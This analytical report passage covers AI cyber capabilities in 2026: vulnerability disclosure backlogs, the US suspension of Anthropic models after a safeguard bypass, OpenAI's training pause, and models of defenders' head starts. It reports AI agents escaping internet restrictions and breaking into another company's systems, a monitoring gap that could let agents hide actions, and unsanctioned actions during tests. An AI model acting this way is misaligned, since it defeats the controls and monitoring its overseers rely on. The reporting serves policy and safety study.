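Other data also show no surge in exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in earlier periods, although the total number of published flaws had risen 45% in six months. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, close to the normal rate. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, found that attackers in those months mostly used AI to add to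 their existing methods. We can't infer from these findings what will happen when attackers have a model as good as Mythos.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic was also scanning open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's count of reports and fixes on that date, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

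| Open-source flaws, running totals | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

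In May, Anthropic explained the small number of fixes partly by the early date, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November, those 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by 22 May, but even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of the reports. Some of the rest may not have needed a fix, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the May reports without checking them first, at least partly because maintainers had asked for them that way. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them.

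Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been fixed and that the company was asking people to trust it without details. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's totals with its public list of individual flaws. The totals included 421 fixes, but the list showed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The number of suspected flaws is therefore a poor measure of the benefit, although outside firms confirmed as real 94% of the 6,376 they had reviewed by November.

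Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the shortage has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. They split the cost of an accepted fix into four parts: generating suspected flaws, checking them, preparing the fix, and having the maintainer review and release it. They add these up and divide by the number of suspected flaws that turn out to be real.

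For example, suppose 100 suspected flaws cost $5,000 each to find and 90 are real. Checking each suspected flaw takes two hours, and each real one takes another three hours to prepare a fix and five to review and release it. If this work costs $100 an hour, the total cost per fix is about $6,600. If AI cuts the cost of finding a suspected flaw to $50, the total falls only about sixfold, to $1,100, because human work costs the same as before and now makes up 95% of the total. Making the search free would save only another $56 per fix.

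The paper offers an economic argument, not a measurement, but Anthropic's experience fits it well. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes. Businesses repairing their own code did much better, using a public Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. New Zealand's contact tracers were overloaded in 2021, much as the maintainers were.

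Mosk's finding that repairs did not slow down does not necessarily contradict this, because his comparison leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. The Zero Day Initiative normally publishes a flaw after the company has fixed it. Anthropic's two-week average for maintainers to fix a serious flaw has the same problem if it counts only the flaws they fixed. Large companies also have paid staff, which volunteers usually lack. Mosk accepts that the flaws companies have found but not yet published may hide a shortage of repair capacity.

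### What lasted after access widened

Installed fixes keep protecting users after access widens. Nobody has measured this benefit, because neither Mosk nor Anthropic can see how many users installed the fixes. Users also seem to have less time to install them. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026.

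The advantage in finding new flaws is temporary, and its value depends on how many are left to find. If the early partners had found most of the flaws in their software, their disclosures should eventually have dropped. Mosk's monthly averages show the opposite for the largest companies.

| Flaws published per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
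| Microsoft (launch partner) | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google (launch partner) | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple (launch partner) | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Oracle | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Intel | 26 | 13 | 18 |

Some of the flaws that the companies disclosed in summer had probably been found in spring, so the figures do not show exactly how fast the companies were finding new ones. But the figures do not suggest that flaws were running out. An attacker who got a similar model in September would probably still have found plenty to use.

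The rise at Oracle and Adobe suggests that companies outside the original group could catch up quickly, although Intel had no such rise. Anthropic has not named the organisations that joined in June, so it is unclear which of these companies had Mythos. Across the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the estimated increase after 2 June was about 34% and could have been due to chance. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that 21 major software organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos. It cautions that easier discovery may not be the only cause.

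Fable 5 did not really test what happens when everyone can search for software flaws, because its safeguards blocked such searches. The test will come when attackers get a comparable model without those safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. At that point, the most avoidable danger will be the flaws that defenders have found but not fixed. Open-source software alone had more than 4,000 reports of such flaws in November, and an attacker's model could find many of the same flaws without access to Anthropic's list.

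## AI restrictions imposed and lifted between June and October 2026

Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview before any outsider had used it. Later restrictions in 2026 were more like lockdowns, because someone imposed them in response to an event and then had to decide when to end them. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

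### Why the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government placed export controls on both. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, which turned a partial restriction into a total one. Italy's coloured zones avoided this problem because each shop's rules depended on its location.

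According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. This let them use the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. If the safeguards had failed seriously, the public could have gained the hacking abilities that Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders.

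Officials had been worried since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in the spring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). David Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had alarmed people, but that there was "some truth to it".

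Anthropic tested whether the bypass had exposed anything unusual. It found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws.

Anthropic had a stake in this result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former chief security officer at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk beyond those that other public models pose, and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, judged the safeguards extremely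 strong both before and after the company improved them.

The disagreement is partly about how much a bypass matters. A minor bypass unlocks only the probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous task, and a universal bypass unlocks a class of them. Anthropic considers the Amazon finding minor, and by 30 June nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5.

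The government had better grounds for acting quickly than for keeping the models offline as long as it did. On 12 June, officials had a report of a bypass and could not know how far it went. A suspended model is easy to switch back on, so a few days offline while experts checked would have been a modest burden. Once tests showed that older models could do the same things, keeping Fable 5 offline did little to stop anyone from doing them. The order was also poorly suited to the problem, because if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American users would have kept access to a model with the bypass still open.

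### How access returned

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared it for a group of trusted cyber defenders on 26 June, after two weeks of negotiation (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This order makes sense if the main question is who uses a model, since the government could approve a short list of US organisations but not the whole public.

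*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs, and it also looks for patterns of misuse, which 100 attempts might well reveal.

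The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. When it blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic argues, the new classifier prevents little harm, and most of the burden falls on programmers. Its main value would then be as extra protection if someone extended the technique to more dangerous tasks.

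Anthropic also made several promises. It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
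- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort an attack would still need
- how easily other people could find the technique

A scale like this could provide the agreed standard for when to act that companies and governments lacked in June. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could match it. The draft commits Anthropic to starting countermeasures immediately for the most severe bypasses, but it doesn't specify the score at which a government should suspend a model or let it return.

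### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

The government had already set out a milder procedure in an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which President Trump signed on 2 June. According to ABC News, the order set up a voluntary framework in which companies would let the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also created a clearinghouse through which government agencies share information about software flaws.

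The framework was still unfinished when the Amazon report appeared, and Fable 5 was already public. It was too late for a review before release, so the government used export controls, which are compulsory.

Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the new models would go first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. ABC News reported that there were about 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June.

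OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and many of the people who defend computer systems. It called the preview the strongest path to a wider release. Compliance was voluntary, but the government had just taken a rival's models offline, which must have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse.

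GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three new models, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI judged it below the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. The company had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to run automated searches for universal bypasses. OpenAI also added a check that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation.

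The preview was partly meant to test whether these safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Twenty trusted customers could help with that, but OpenAI could learn little about misuse from them because they were the people least likely to attempt it. To test for misuse, OpenAI relied on hired testers and its own automated attacks.

OpenAI planned to make all three models generally available "in the coming weeks". Its announcement gave no date and listed no results that the preview had to produce before release. The executive order's limit of up to 30 days is more definite, but it restricts how long officials can take, and reaching it does not make a model safer.

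Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that a framework, apparently the one under the June order, relied on the terms "sufficient national risk" and "state of the art models" without defining them. A company therefore could not tell in advance whether its next model would need a review.

By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to test models before release. This is compatible with its complaint in June that officials were approving individual customers without settled rules. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. But Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI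 pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI had already stopped much of its own research use of frontier models over the summer, after models in its July security tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then reviewed each kind of work separately and let it resume once it met new security requirements, starting with safety research. Many tasks were still on hold on 18 August. This resembles a move down through lockdown levels, except that each activity had its own condition for reopening.

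The new requirements included wider monitoring and stronger separation from the internet, which OpenAI had designed so that a model could not gain access through one compromised system alone. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety case for the run, a structured argument that the risks were acceptable, rested on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption,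 but the monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

But stopping the run took two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed for its most serious alerts in August. After the summer's improvements, detection worked well, but the barrier still had a gap and the response was still slow.

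OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. It first stopped only the affected run, then extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and to any use of them with tools. Condon dates the extension to around 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted only about a week.

The company set two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. To do this, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They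 have now released one, which protects anyone who installs it, including people with no connection to OpenAI.

OpenAI published this account on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The conditions were clearer than a promise to wait until it felt confident, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had met them. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. They reported that one of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

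### Training without the internet

After the pause, OpenAI stopped allowing frontier models live internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026), *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The run that caused the pause was already supposed to be offline, so this rule alone would not have prevented the incident. OpenAI also added two independent layers of blocking, which matters more for such runs because a model has to get past both to reach the internet.

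OpenAI can also now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, using a central control system. This is not directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September, which included the time people took to investigate and decide. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system now halts the work automatically. This matters more than the 35-second halt, which still depends on staff deciding to use it.

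OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The internet ban ends when training ends, and during internal deployment employees use the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. As the model advances, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour, which it admits is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm by itself during research.

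This is a tiered system with an explicit rule for moving down a tier, which most of the AI proposals lacked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should also have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

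### What ended each restriction

| Restriction in 2026 | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 suspended from 12 June | Negotiation; the government approved some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June | Promises of earlier government testing |
| Fable 5 suspended from 12 June | A new classifier and negotiation; the government lifted the controls on 30 June | The classifier, and the same promises |
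| GPT-5.6 limited to approved partners from 26 June | OpenAI planned a wider release within weeks | A voluntary review process with undefined terms |
| OpenAI's pause from 20 September | Repairs and further testing; training resumed on 1 October | No live internet in frontier training, extra barriers and faster halts |

OpenAI's pause has the clearest link between the reason for the restriction and the reason for ending it. A barrier failed, and work resumed after the company had repaired and tested it. The link is less clear for Anthropic's models. A bypass of Fable 5 led to the suspension, and Anthropic blocked it, but Anthropic's own tests found that the bypass had added little danger. Mythos 5 returned because the government approved its users, and Anthropic reports no new safeguard for it. Negotiation may therefore have contributed as much to ending the restrictions as the classifier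 did.

None of these restrictions left a permanent legal rule about access in place. Anthropic can break its promises, and OpenAI can reconnect its training systems to the internet, though both would have to explain why. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear, so it does not regard its current safeguards as final.

### Evidence of results

Nobody has measured how much harm any of these restrictions prevented. Researchers could compare England's tier 3 areas with similar areas in tier 2, but the suspension removed Fable 5 from everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. The figure of more than 99% measures how well a classifier blocks one technique, not how many attacks that technique would have caused.

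The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during security tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mythos 5 took most of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Restricted models can therefore behave badly even when professionals use them, which is a reason for caution about vetting users as the only safeguard. The figures don't measure whether the restrictions helped, and comparing the models' safety would require the number of tests each took.

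Reuters reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number comes from a review of past activity and could keep rising even if the agents now behave better. Wider testing similarly complicated the Philippines' case counts in 2020. Judging the autumn changes would require OpenAI to publish incidents per million tasks before and after 1 October, using the same monitoring for both periods.

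The drawbacks are a little clearer. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, and said that the new security requirements had considerably delayed research. Anthropic's users lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and then got a version that refused harmless requests more often.

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their work may provide independent evidence on OpenAI's safeguards, but they are starting six weeks after the pause ended, too late to observe directly how the old controls worked.

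## How long a head start from restricted AI access lasts

A company that withholds a model delays access to its capabilities only until someone else offers a similar model. After that, the restriction mostly inconveniences the company's own customers. The value of a programme like Glasswing therefore depends on how quickly other developers catch up and how many flaws defenders fix before then.

### GPT-2 in 2019

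OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, 264 days after the announcement (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

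By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's head start had lasted 189 days. It withheld its own full model for another 75 days, while anyone could download their version.

In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. Since the Brown copy had caused no visible wave of misuse either, the danger was probably smaller than OpenAI had feared. The delay may have prevented little, and OpenAI mostly gained knowledge from it. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had a more definite use for the time, because they could fix particular flaws.

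### How far open-weight models trail

The head start certainly ends when a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Most recent estimates put open-weight models three to six months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model reaches a score to when an open-weight model matches it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

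*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, uses a different method and estimates closed models' lead at 4.4 months. The best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can, and the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models therefore reached the open models' current level about 5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months ago.

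These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, so public benchmarks would understate the lag if developers of open models do this more than others.

For Glasswing, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the average lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated network attack that Mythos Preview sometimes completed, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten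 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Comparisons of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with closed models vary greatly with the test. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws on one public benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), though Fable 5's classifiers block many such requests, which may have lowered its score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several security tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

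A lag measured on past models can mislead after a sudden advance. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match the jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag also depends on when developers release their weights. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first, and Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights to finish safety work. Even after release, not everyone who downloads a model has the hardware to run it. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips working together.

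A rival's closed model can end a head start sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. From then on, keeping a similar ability from attackers also depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs access to the answers but not to the stronger model's parameters.

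Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios. If it is true, GLM-5.2 still fell well short of the models it was distilled from. It came out 54 days after GPT-5.5 became public, but CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

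Commey's model gives each route to a similar AI system, such as independent development, theft or distillation, a constant chance of success per unit of time, and adds these rates together. If independent development and distillation would each take a year on average, an attacker who pursues both would succeed in six months on average, and blocking distillation would double that to a year.

Limiting a model to approved users blocks most distillation, because outsiders cannot collect its answers. Releasing a public version with safeguards blocks less. Fable 5 refuses to look for security flaws, but a model trained on its answers to ordinary programming questions might still gain some of that skill.

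### A race between defenders and attackers

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of a new AI model as a game. The developer first chooses a window, W, the number of weeks for which defenders have the new model while attackers have only the previous one. A defender and an attacker then race over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action a week.

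The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a fix that the defender has shipped. Shipping a finished fix always takes one week. Every other step succeeds with a weekly probability κ that depends on the AI model, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average.

The assumed probabilities with Mythos Preview are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a fix and 0.37 for testing it. With Opus 4.6, they are 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.29. Adding up the steps gives these averages for a single flaw, excluding attacks built from a shipped fix.

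| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a fix after | Attacker has an exploit after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model helps the attacker more than the defender, so Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than the model's capability. A better model also does not make users install fixes faster. In the game, installation takes nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days, and an attacker's weekly damage is proportional to the share of users who have not installed the fix.

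The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a cost for each week of delay:

U = u − c × W

Here u is the defender's welfare, a negative number made up of damage and the cost of using the model, and c is the weekly cost of delay. A longer window protects defenders for longer but costs the developer more. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. This window reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

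Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation for four successive pairs of models, drawing the probabilities at random 150 times for each pair. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. The probabilities came from GPT-5.1 playing five security experts who read benchmark results, so the conclusion holds despite disagreement among the five, but their estimates may still be wrong.

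The length of the window is much less certain than its existence. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks, and real defenders have thousands of flaws to deal with. The harm from delay is also an assumption, since there are no public data on it, and assuming greater harm shortens the window.

The most important assumption here is that attackers stay one generation behind for the whole window. A 168-day window starting on 7 April ends on 22 September. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November, possibly before the window closed. The game leaves out competition between developers, so it can't be used to work out how a developer should respond to an open-weight model catching up.

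There is some evidence for the gap. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that it found and fixed 271 flaws in the Firefox browser with Mythos Preview before any public release of the model, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

### When attackers can find a substitute

Commey starts from the possibility that Landolt and colleagues leave out. Attackers may find another model during the window, and the approved defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before that happens and before the public release. Suppose defenders do this at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the window lasts for a time τ. The probability that defenders succeed is

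P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's illustrative rates imply that defenders need nearly five months on average and attackers nearly 13. The table also includes a case where attackers need only six months, which is closer to the measured lag on security tasks.

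| Window | Attackers need 13 months on average | Attackers need 6 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 38% |
| 6 months | 60% | 50% |
| 12 months | 70% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 56% |

With the faster attackers, doubling a six-month window raises the chance of success only from 50% to 55%, while halving the time defenders need raises it to 69%. A developer that wants a useful head start may therefore do better to spend money on repairs than to hold the model back longer. Commey cautions that the lag between releases is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs, which nobody has measured.

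As attackers get faster, the first factor approaches zero. If the head start is the only benefit of waiting and any delay has some downside, the best window also shrinks to zero, because defenders would almost never manage to use the delay.

Commey's full model need not reach that limit, because waiting has other benefits. The window ends when the weights are published, which is irreversible. Commey treats publication as a one-time loss of 0.38 units and discounts future losses at 35% a year. Postponing publication by a year lowers the present value of that loss by 0.11, to 0.27, while the delay itself causes a direct loss of 0.10. Delay also keeps the capability from amateurs, who have no other way to get it, however quickly experts find one. But the public has to wait for the benefits of an open model.

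The full model compares four policies: permanent control, a defenders-first window, publishing weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none. Publishing with safeguards is best in 43.6% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and the window is best in 31.3%. This is compatible with the 80% to 95% in *The Oracle's Gambit*, which does not consider publishing with safeguards or the benefits of having many more defenders. None of these percentages is the probability that a policy is right. When Commey widens the ranges of the assumptions, the share of combinations in which permanent control is best rises from 18.3% to 32.3%.

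### What a head start removes

Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 15% of the remaining ones each month. After n months, they have fixed 1 − 0.85ⁿ of the original flaws. A three-month head start lets them fix 39%, and a six-month one lets them fix 62%. They fix fewer in the second three months than in the first because fewer are left.

But programmers keep writing new flaws. If they add 50 a month, the total falls by 42% in six months instead of 62%, and it cannot fall below 333, where the 15% removed each month equals the 50 added. Using the model to check code before release would lower that minimum.

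Users also have to install the fixes. If that takes two months, only fixes released in the first four months of a six-month head start will protect anyone by the time it ends.

| Reduction in flaws that attackers can use | 3-month head start | 6-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes work at once, no new flaws | 39% | 62% |
| 50 new flaws a month | 26% | 42% |
| Two months to install fixes | 15% | 48% |
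| Both | 0% | 22% |

In the last row, three months of fixing only keeps the number of usable flaws at its starting level. Without any fixing, the number would have grown to 1,150, so the work helps, but defenders are no safer than before. All of the reduction comes in the second three months. A short head start can be worth much less than half of one twice as long.

The 15% is an assumption and is probably too high for volunteers, since open-source maintainers were known to have fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. Mosk's figures showed no sign that flaws were running out at large companies.

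Attackers can also exploit flaws before users install the fixes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed one click from the victim. Getting fixes to users quickly is therefore as much a part of the head start as finding the flaws.

### Building defences instead of restricting access

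Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restriction becomes less practical over time. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered to train an equally good model for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a rule set at a fixed level of capability has to cover more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps individuals. Restriction blocks useful work along with harmful work.

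They therefore want more effort to go into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance means making the attempt harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence means stopping the attack from succeeding, for example by fixing flaws, and remedy means limiting the damage, for example with backup power for hospitals. A backup generator works whichever model the attacker used, so it still helps after a rival catches up.

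Adaptation is slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is a good reason to combine adaptation with restriction, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society time to adapt. The disagreement is about which should get most of the effort, and the example above favours adaptation once a restriction has only a few months left to run.

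### When restriction reduces safety

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) goes further and argues that restricting open-weight models can make people less safe if it leaves them no supervised alternative. Some would turn to unapproved tools or to providers in countries with weaker rules, where authorities see less of what they do. Others would depend more on foreign cloud companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs.

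The evidence for this displacement is indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. US authorities also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips. Both cases show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows that a restriction increased harm overall. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce risks, particularly for extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel some of the gain. The proposed alternative, verification built into chips, would take years to cover those already in use.

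Commey argues more precisely that restriction gives capable attackers an advantage over excluded defenders if the attackers find substitutes faster. At Commey's illustrative rates, capable attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and excluded defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the model would then increase access slightly more for excluded defenders than for capable attackers. But it would increase access most for amateur attackers, who had almost no chance of finding a substitute, so the argument is strongest where amateurs could do little harm.

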